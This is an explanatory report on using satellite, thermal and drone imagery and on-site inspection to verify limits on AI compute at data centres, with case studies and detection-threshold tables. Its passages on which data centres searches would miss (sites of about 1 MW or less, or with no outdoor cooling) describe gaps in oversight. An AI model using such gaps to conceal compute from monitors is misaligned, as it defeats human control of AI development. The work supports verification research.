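# Satellite monitoring of AI data centres and on-site inspection

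## What would satellites and inspectors be asked to check?

Governments have long used satellite monitoring and on-site inspection to check whether other governments are keeping nuclear arms control agreements. Researchers now propose using both methods on data centres, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They fear that AI could help malicious actors, set states against each other or escape human control, and they doubt that rival countries will hold back if they can only trust each other to do the same. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey of the subject, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think states may be much more willing to agree on rules that they can reliably check.

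As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI computing exists, and the rules that satellites and inspectors might one day check are still drafts by researchers and campaigners. The nearest thing to a limit is a promise Donald Trump announced on 20 November, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said the two had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. The presidents also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An earlier agreement, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* covered in September, provides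 for talks. Within the United States, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed an accord with the administration, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists external audits and internal controls among its terms. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development.

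### Why the limits fall on chips

Developers train an AI model by using chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms as well as more chips, but chips are easier to control because algorithms can be emailed across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its case for verification on three facts about AI chips: they are expensive, they are specialised, and frontier work requires thousands of them.

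Also, few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement proposals, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Large numbers of chips running together also need a substantial building, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, which is why people first considered monitoring them by satellite.

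Chips are only a proxy for AI capability, which is what the drafters worry about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A fixed limit would allow more capable models every year, and a limit that kept pace would have to cover ever smaller groups of chips. Their draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms. Satellites cannot help police that restriction, and the draft relies instead on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

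Wasil and colleagues divide the possible breaches of a hardware agreement into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A data centre is a physical object with a location and a size, whereas a training run is a temporary activity inside one.

### Chips, megawatts and H100-equivalents

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the computing work those chips can do. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the conversion used for Epoch's public database of large AI data centres. Epoch adds up the peak number of 8-bit calculations per second that all the chips on a site can perform, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for a single H100. The unit also works for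 sites with other makers' chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a figure of 199,000 H100-equivalents for a Nebraska site that runs on Google's own processors.

IT power is the electricity, in megawatts (MW), that a data centre's computers draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. When Epoch AI has no better evidence of a facility's total power, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

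Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 MW, though the true figure may be somewhat higher. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, and if the servers, network and storage around it add as much as Epoch AI assumes for non-Nvidia servers (a factor of 1.74), the IT power comes to about 12 MW. A site of either size is small by current standards. The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, and individual sites range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene, the Texas complex that OpenAI uses, at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents.

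Data centres differ in how much computing capacity they get from each megawatt. On these estimates, Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Google's Omaha site about 840, because their chips are of different makes and generations. Someone who knew only the two sites' electricity supply would misjudge their relative computing capacity by nearly half.

### How low would the limit be?

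A training threshold is a limit on the total number of calculations that may go into training one model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Some proposals also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Even a slow cluster can exceed a training threshold if its owner leaves it running long enough.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four cover verification methods but don't set a threshold. The other four set thresholds that differ widely. They are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the table, the H100 figures beside the speed limits from *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* were converted at Epoch AI's 8-bit rate.

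| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitors or licenses training runs above | Bans computing speeds above | Monitors or licenses computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 50 H100s) |
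| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 50,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 500 H100s) |

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would start to forbid training. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter limit. By their account, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so their treaty would forbid repeating that training run. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford.

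The threshold also determines what sort of building a verifier has to look for. If chips run at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 would need little more than a day. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 10,000 chips would need over three years, while a site the size of Stargate Abilene would need under two weeks. A government enforcing only the ban with the highest threshold could therefore concentrate on very large sites, but enforcing the one with the lowest would also mean looking for a few racks in an ordinary office building.

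### Looking from outside and going in

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) defines national technical means as state-owned technologies for checking compliance from a distance. Satellites are the main example, and radar that tracks missile tests is another. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly for anything a state can do without the suspect's permission, including rewarding whistleblowers and studying customs records. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing satellites with inspectors. However, satellite images are no longer available only to governments. Epoch AI, a private research group, buys high-resolution images from commercial vendors such as Vantor and Airbus.

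An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a state's territory. It requires the state's consent, which the state may give in advance by signing a treaty.

Many arms control agreements oblige each party to list what it has and where. A facility on the list is a declared site, and one that the state has left off is an undeclared site. Baker argues that even false reports help, because they commit a cheating state to details. If a country reports only its total number of missiles, a rival must find most of the bases to expose a lie, whereas a visit to one base may be enough if the country has reported the number at each.

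Routine inspections check the list of declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visits declared nuclear facilities to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Several treaties gave the United States and Russia a quota of visits to each other's sites. A challenge inspection, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a visit at short notice to any site, declared or not, where a party suspects a breach. Baker says such visits are needed because a satellite image may be ambiguous and a document from an intelligence agency may be a forgery. An agreement can require a trigger for a challenge inspection, meaning evidence that entitles a party or an agency to ask for one.

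Negotiators can also adjust how much each method reveals. Under cooperative measures, a state makes its facilities easier to observe from outside. Some nuclear treaties, for example, required the parties to open roofs so that satellites could photograph the missiles beneath. Managed access limits what inspectors see during a visit by letting the host cover or withhold sensitive items, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

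### Finding a site, measuring it, and knowing its use

Discussions of "verifying" a limit on AI often run together three jobs that call for different evidence.

One task would be to find data centres that nobody has reported. Inspectors are of little use at the start because they need an address. Satellites can cover a whole country, but analysts must be able to tell what the buildings in the images are. Epoch AI's database gives an idea of how incomplete a search can be even when owners are not hiding their sites. It draws on company announcements, news, building permits and satellite images, and gives priority to the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%, and warns that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of the rest. A government with spies and its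 own satellites would presumably do better, but it might also face an opponent who was trying to hide.

When a site is already known, the verifier wants to find out how much compute it holds, perhaps to compare it with a declaration or a cap on computing speed. From outside, an analyst can estimate IT power from the cooling equipment, then infer the number of chips by assuming their type. Inspectors on site could count the chips. Much nuclear inspection is just as simple. Baker describes inspectors who count items, measure them with tape and tip cans of nuclear material to judge their weight.

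The hardest thing to check is what the chips are doing. A company may use the same chips to serve a chatbot to the public or to train a model that an agreement forbids, and inspectors enforcing a training threshold would have to tell the two apart. Outsiders may not even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of 96 sites in its records, and labels some of those names speculative, because the contracts under which AI companies rent chips are often secret. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report how the chips are used. Wasil and colleagues doubt that visits alone would reveal an unauthorised training run, and think the chips would probably have to keep some form of activity log.

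An agreement could fail at any of these points. Inspectors could know everything about the declared sites and still miss violations at data centres that a party had kept secret. Even if every data centre in the world had been located, no one could enforce a training threshold without being able to tell what went on inside them.

Remote monitoring might replace inspection for some of this work, or it might only prompt a visit. Resolving that technical question would not settle the political one of whether a state would accept monitoring from outside while refusing to let anyone in. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only what is technically feasible, and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before the limits of the technology do.

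## What does a satellite show of an AI data centre?

If a verifier already knows where a data centre is, satellite images can help check what its owner has declared. Most of these images are optical, meaning that they record reflected sunlight and look like photographs taken from above. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to show that builders have cleared land or put up a large hall. Commercial vendors sell images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, vendors charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a single recent image can cost several thousand dollars. The guide covers "hyperscale" data centres,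 those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW, and takes most of its examples from the United States.

### Visible features

Much of a data centre's power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. Chillers are refrigeration machines that remove heat from the fluid circulating through the halls, and cooling towers release heat into the atmosphere. Some sites have both. The Federation of American Scientists considers a resolution of 50 centimetres good enough for most of the features in the table, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires a resolution better than 30 centimetres.

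| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, usually with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses look similar, but have only lorries and loading bays around them |
| Substation | A grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | It may be indoors, or may supply a neighbouring site |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | The power plant may be somewhere else |
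| Backup generators | Rows of thin boxes without fans, close to the hall | 50 cm | They are smaller than turbines and have few distinctive marks |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with large round fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers also have large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans on top | Better than 30 cm for the fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

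No single feature identifies an AI data centre, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three on the scale of a data centre. Designs vary by country. Builders in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations inside buildings, so an analyst who had studied only American sites might not recognise a data centre there.

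Satellite images do not show the racks of chips once the roof is on. In earlier images, the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will go. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using these images to estimate how much equipment a finished hall will hold. An inspectorate would therefore benefit from an archive of images that starts before construction.

### From fans to chips

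In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study the governance of AI compute, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because analysts would struggle to work out the number of chips at a site, the type of chip or the power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that optical satellites cannot detect chips indoors, but replies that the images can still confirm what a company has built, how far construction has progressed and roughly how much capacity the site has.

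Whether analysts really can estimate capacity depends largely on Epoch AI's method, which starts with the cooling. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat that a site can remove indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI gets from a picture to a figure for AI compute in six steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and the fans on each.
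2. They estimate how much heat one unit can remove. For this they use a statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It relates a unit's capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit.
3. They multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power.
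4. They work out which chips the site probably contains. If the owner has not disclosed this, they look at which chips the owner had recently acquired and allow three months for installation. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, they assume Nvidia's B200.
5. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers, network and other computing equipment. This gives the number of chips.
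6. They convert the chips' combined peak speed into H100-equivalents.

A mistake in the first step can ruin the estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the error after learning what the equipment was.

The second step has a wide margin of error even if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. The heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its owner runs it, and a picture does not show fan speed. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate.

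Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had used these reference figures to tune the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how well it would do at a new site. A further analysis found that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is about a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

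One of the checks used a building at Google's Omaha site. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. The two figures agree closely, but the check tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each building at Omaha at 79 MW, little more than a third of that capacity. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling. An analyst who had only the picture and assumed that the computers needed all of the cooling would have greatly overestimated their power.

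Epoch AI therefore combines the cooling estimate with other evidence where it can. For Stargate Abilene, it had six estimates of each building's total power, including reported capacities and calculations from the number of chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. They trust a calculation from a known number of chips more than one from cooling equipment, but owners seldom publish the number. Air quality permits also help, because they list each backup generator and its capacity, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load.

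The fourth step, guessing the type of chip, adds an error unrelated to image quality. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how large that error can be. Elon Musk's company xAI built the site, and SpaceXAI now owns it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a September 2025 image showing 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, and adds 14% for other computing equipment to get an IT power of 239 MW. It rates the cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents.

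An analyst who estimated the 239 MW correctly but assumed that the chips were H100s would have missed more than a third of the computing capacity. Epoch AI allows 139 MW for 100,000 H100s at the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis. At that rate, 239 MW would supply about 172,000 H100s.

### The estimate for Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is also the Federation of American Scientists' example of how well the cooling method works. Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation describes as in line with a published capacity of 300 MW. But the range is so wide that it would have been equally in line with a true capacity of 210 or 490 MW.

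It is also unclear whether 300 MW is the right figure for comparison. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, planned to supply that much from the grid, but xAI also had its own gas turbines on the site. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the market-data firm Cleanview, adds about 198 MW from the 12 remaining turbines, for a total of roughly 500 MW. Some of that may be spare capacity. The Colossus estimate was therefore right to within a factor of about two, and nobody outside the company could say much more than that from the cooling equipment alone.

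The Federation's analyst could make a more precise estimate from the substations, but only with the help of labels from the utility. In 2024 the utility had published a satellite image with labels on an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a planned 150 MW one. A later image showed a third substation about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI had requested that amount and that a new substation would provide it.

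The current estimate is narrower because the owner and its customer have disclosed more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on Musk's account of which chips xAI had installed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and described it as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's figures.

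Changes to cooling equipment can also make a site appear to lose capacity. In September 2025 xAI was replacing chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's operating capacity from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November. Its timeline for the site includes no removal of chips in between. An inspectorate that checked the site only in October might have suspected that chips had been removed.

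### Why power alone does not give compute

Other data centres also differ in computing capacity per megawatt, as Stargate Abilene and Google's Omaha site do. New Carlisle, an Indiana data centre that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has the most IT power in Epoch AI's ranking of known sites. Colossus 2 draws less power but has the most AI compute, because its Nvidia chips do more calculations per unit of energy than Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia where the difference is even larger.

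| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

Colossus 2 has about 49% more computing capacity per megawatt than New Carlisle and about two and a half times as much as Horinger. These ratios depend on Epoch AI's judgement of which chips each site contains. That judgement has support from the companies for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. Epoch AI also has to assume how full the halls are at Horinger, and adjusts its figures using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the surrounding district.

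Buildings of the same design can hold very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each of Google's three working buildings at Omaha at 79 MW. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, contains 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third, which opened in 2026, about 111,000. It expects a fifth building, due in 2028, to have about 400,000 with the same power. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones, the building's compute could rise severalfold without additional cooling.

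Analysts cannot use cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest known site by IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* says the site has no external cooling equipment, because Amazon cools the halls directly with air. It is an exception to the claim in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the massive chillers on which large data centres depend are hard to hide. Analysts instead estimate the site's capacity from permits, company statements and the number of buildings in use. They generally assume that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, and also check whether the generators around it look finished. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI believed were operating.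 Epoch AI expects direct air cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into each hall.

Heim and Pilz's scepticism has therefore proved more justified for chips than for power. Analysts can often estimate a known site's power to within a factor of 1.4, which is more accurate than Heim and Pilz expected in 2024. But analysts still learn the type of chip mainly from companies, or guess it from what the owner has bought. A government that wanted to conceal its chips would presumably publish neither their type nor its purchases, but on-site inspectors could read the chips' labels.

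### Checking what companies claim

Satellite images have been effective at exposing false claims about construction. Khazna Data Centers, the largest data centre builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with free satellite images of the site. The first announcement was accurate, as a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth.

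On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show builders still adding what look like concrete slabs. The metal frames first appear close to completion in an image from 22 August. The Federation's analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By late August, the company's original promise to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic, and Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

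Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress. A government breaking an agreement would instead try to make a site look smaller or less advanced than it was. The same series of images would also help in that case if the building work was outdoors, but fitting new chips into a finished hall would leave far less to photograph.

Colossus 2 offers a test of power estimates made from satellite images. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached 1 gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's later filing supports the lower figure. It describes a first cluster of 210 MW and a second of 220 MW, and Epoch AI concluded from images that the second was not in operation until about April. By June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had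 enough cooling equipment to support about 850 MW of IT power and that its turbines made about 900 MW available. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers alone. This is good evidence that analysts can detect a large exaggeration from satellite images, though Epoch AI had seen the filing when it decided which cluster each image showed.

Epoch AI's predictions have been less accurate. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. Its later timeline puts the site at 490 MW of IT power in April, or roughly 690 MW of total power at Epoch AI's usual ratio. The site passes 1 gigawatt only in June. Images are more reliable for measuring what a builder has finished than for predicting when the rest will be ready.

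The best-known discovery at Colossus 1 came from an aeroplane. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight that campaigners commissioned to check the site showed 35 on 31 March 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation's analyst thinks a satellite image could also have revealed the original breach. This matters for an international agreement because a state can close its airspace to foreign aircraft but cannot stop satellites from passing overhead.

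A later dispute over xAI's turbines shows the limits of counting. xAI powers Colossus 2 with turbines at a former power station across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. When civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026 over turbines without permits, they believed there were 33, but the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI was adding turbines that spring, so the counts may differ partly because they were made on different dates. The legal dispute was over whether the turbines needed permits, which a count could not settle. The regulator exempts them for up to a year because they are mounted on trailers, while environmental lawyers argue that federal law treats them as stationary. Satellite evidence could settle disputes under an AI agreement only if the agreement clearly defined what counts as a data centre or as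 AI compute.

### Is the site running?

A completed data centre may have no working chips in it, and one that is operating may be partly idle. Epoch AI estimates that the average power consumption of large AI data centres is typically 60–80% of their capacity. Counting cooling units therefore gives an upper limit on a site's activity, and analysts need other signs to judge whether it is operating.

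The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images better for following construction than for monitoring activity. Once a site is complete, little changes on the outside, and the cars in the car park show only that staff are present. Very sharp images may show more. Epoch AI relied partly on coloured streaks on the cooling tower fans to judge that buildings at Horinger had started operating. Satellite cameras often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a fan can leave a coloured streak when it is spinning. In March 2026 the analysts also noticed water vapour above the towers of one building, but none above another that still had a crane over it. They concluded that the second building was not yet operating at full capacity. By May, the second building's fans were also leaving coloured streaks.

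Thermal imagery gives more direct evidence of whether a data centre is running. A thermal satellite records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. If the chips in a hall are working, the chillers, cooling towers and transformers outside should be warmer than when the site is idle. Heat could therefore reveal that a hall which looks finished is not in use, or that a supposedly closed one is still running. It would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

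Until recently, publicly available thermal images were too coarse for this. On 30 March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive claims that its cameras are 30 times as powerful as those on the American Landsat and European Copernicus satellites, enough to pick out a vehicle rather than just a building. Infrared cameras detect heat that reaches the outside of a building and cannot see through its roof, despite the article's headline. At 3.5 metres, one of the large fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide, so analysts would still need an optical image to count the equipment.

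Governments may have better instruments. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Those images might satisfy American officials, but they would do little to persuade other parties to an agreement unless the United States released them.

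SatVu promotes its images as a way to monitor data centres, but has published little evidence of how well they work. In a press release, SatVu (2025) included a thermal image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which parts were active and which were dormant. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so the image does not show how an AI data centre would look. SatVu called the activity "near-real-time", but Payload, a space industry publication, reported that the image came from HotSat-1, an earlier satellite whose camera had failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite operated from June to December 2023, so the image was about two years old. SatVu did not publish any electricity readings to compare with the image.

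The first pictures from HotSat-2, published in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show refineries in Cuba and India and a gas plant in Australia rather than data centres. SatVu says it imaged the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude oil. In its marketing piece *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu also promises to show when data centres start operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and regardless of the weather. The claim about weather is doubtful because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

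SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a better demonstration, a drone flight over a Nebius data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. Industry data listed one 50 MW hall there as operational since October 2025. The drone's ordinary camera showed a finished building with all its cooling units on the roof, which an analyst might well have counted as 50 MW of working capacity. Its thermal camera showed that the units were uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the hall was not yet running.

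SynMax sells such surveys, and its report includes no confirmation from Nebius. A drone flies much closer than a satellite, and could not enter another country's airspace without permission. But the principle is sound, and Epoch AI, which does not sell thermal images, sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating. The published satellite demonstrations come from the vendor. A convincing independent test would compare thermal images of several AI data centres with their metered electricity use, ideally including some partly idle halls. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imagery to future research.

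Radar satellites emit microwaves and record the reflections, so they can take images at night and through cloud. Optical satellites may go weeks without a clear view of a cloudy region, and radar could show a new hall or substation built during that time. However, radar does not measure heat, and its images are harder to interpret than photographs. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar, too, only as a subject for further research, and does not estimate how accurately an analyst could use it to count chillers or generators.

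## How small or well hidden a data centre would satellites miss?

An analyst who knows where a data centre is can usually estimate its power, but an inspectorate looking for undeclared sites would first have to pick out a few suspicious buildings from millions of ordinary ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the detectability of large-scale computing among the main arguments for controlling AI through its hardware. The largest sites are detectable, but small ones are less so. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would use satellites to look for hidden chips. None of them includes an estimate of how small a data centre would have to be for the search to miss it.

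### Searching without an address

Finding a data centre in satellite images depends heavily on other information, even when nobody is hiding the site. Epoch AI usually hears of a data centre before looking for it in images. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted its analysts to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the analysts searched images of the area for newly cleared land, looked more closely at the buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. When they can't find a site in images, they look for permits and other documents, which often give a more exact address.

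Analysts have also found sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, they noticed data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They can therefore recognise a large data centre they were not looking for, at least where data centres are common.

Searching a whole country would be harder. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate detecting data centre construction by satellite as highly feasible, and think it could be ready in under a year. But they doubt that images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and suggest that cooling may be the main difference between data centres and other industrial buildings. Smaller data centres use less power and so need less cooling, which makes them harder to tell apart from those buildings.

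### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten considered what cooling equipment a satellite would see at data centres of several sizes. They then used a 2018 government survey to find how common that equipment is on American commercial buildings. The last two columns of the table give their judgement of whether a satellite search would work.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary US commercial buildings with such equipment | If the owner is not hiding the site | If the owner is hiding it |
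|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large numbers of cooling towers or chillers | Very few on this scale | Works | Partly works |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | Works | Fails |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor area | Fails | Fails |
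| 100 | About 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, 58% of floor area | Fails | Fails |

Huawei's Horinger site, where satellite images showed the cooling fans turning, is close to the largest size in the table.

Satellite images could reveal a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling, which is unusually large for the building. Computers drawing 10 MW fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but they need the sort of cooling towers that are common only on buildings more than nine times as large.

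At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment no longer stands out for the size of the building, because hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices of a similar size use the same chillers as a 1 MW data centre. Central chillers are found on 3% of all commercial buildings, and cooling towers on 3% of the smaller ones, so rarity alone does not explain why the search fails. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container, and the units that cool them look like ordinary air conditioning.

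Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles. Koopmanschap and Barten think they would partly work for a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents. But like satellites, aircraft and drones can observe only the outside of the building.

This analysis assumes that data centres of a given size use typical cooling equipment. Amazon was not trying to hide its New Carlisle site, but the site has no such equipment outdoors, so a search that relied on spotting it could miss even a data centre that large. The survey also covers only the United States, and cooling towers may be more or less common on ordinary buildings elsewhere.

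Outdoor cooling equipment, though, can be easy to see even on a site only a little above 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 16 MW of IT power and about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of one building before its walls were finished. But they already knew where to look, so the example doesn't show that a search would have found the site.

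### The evidence for a limit of 10 MW

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

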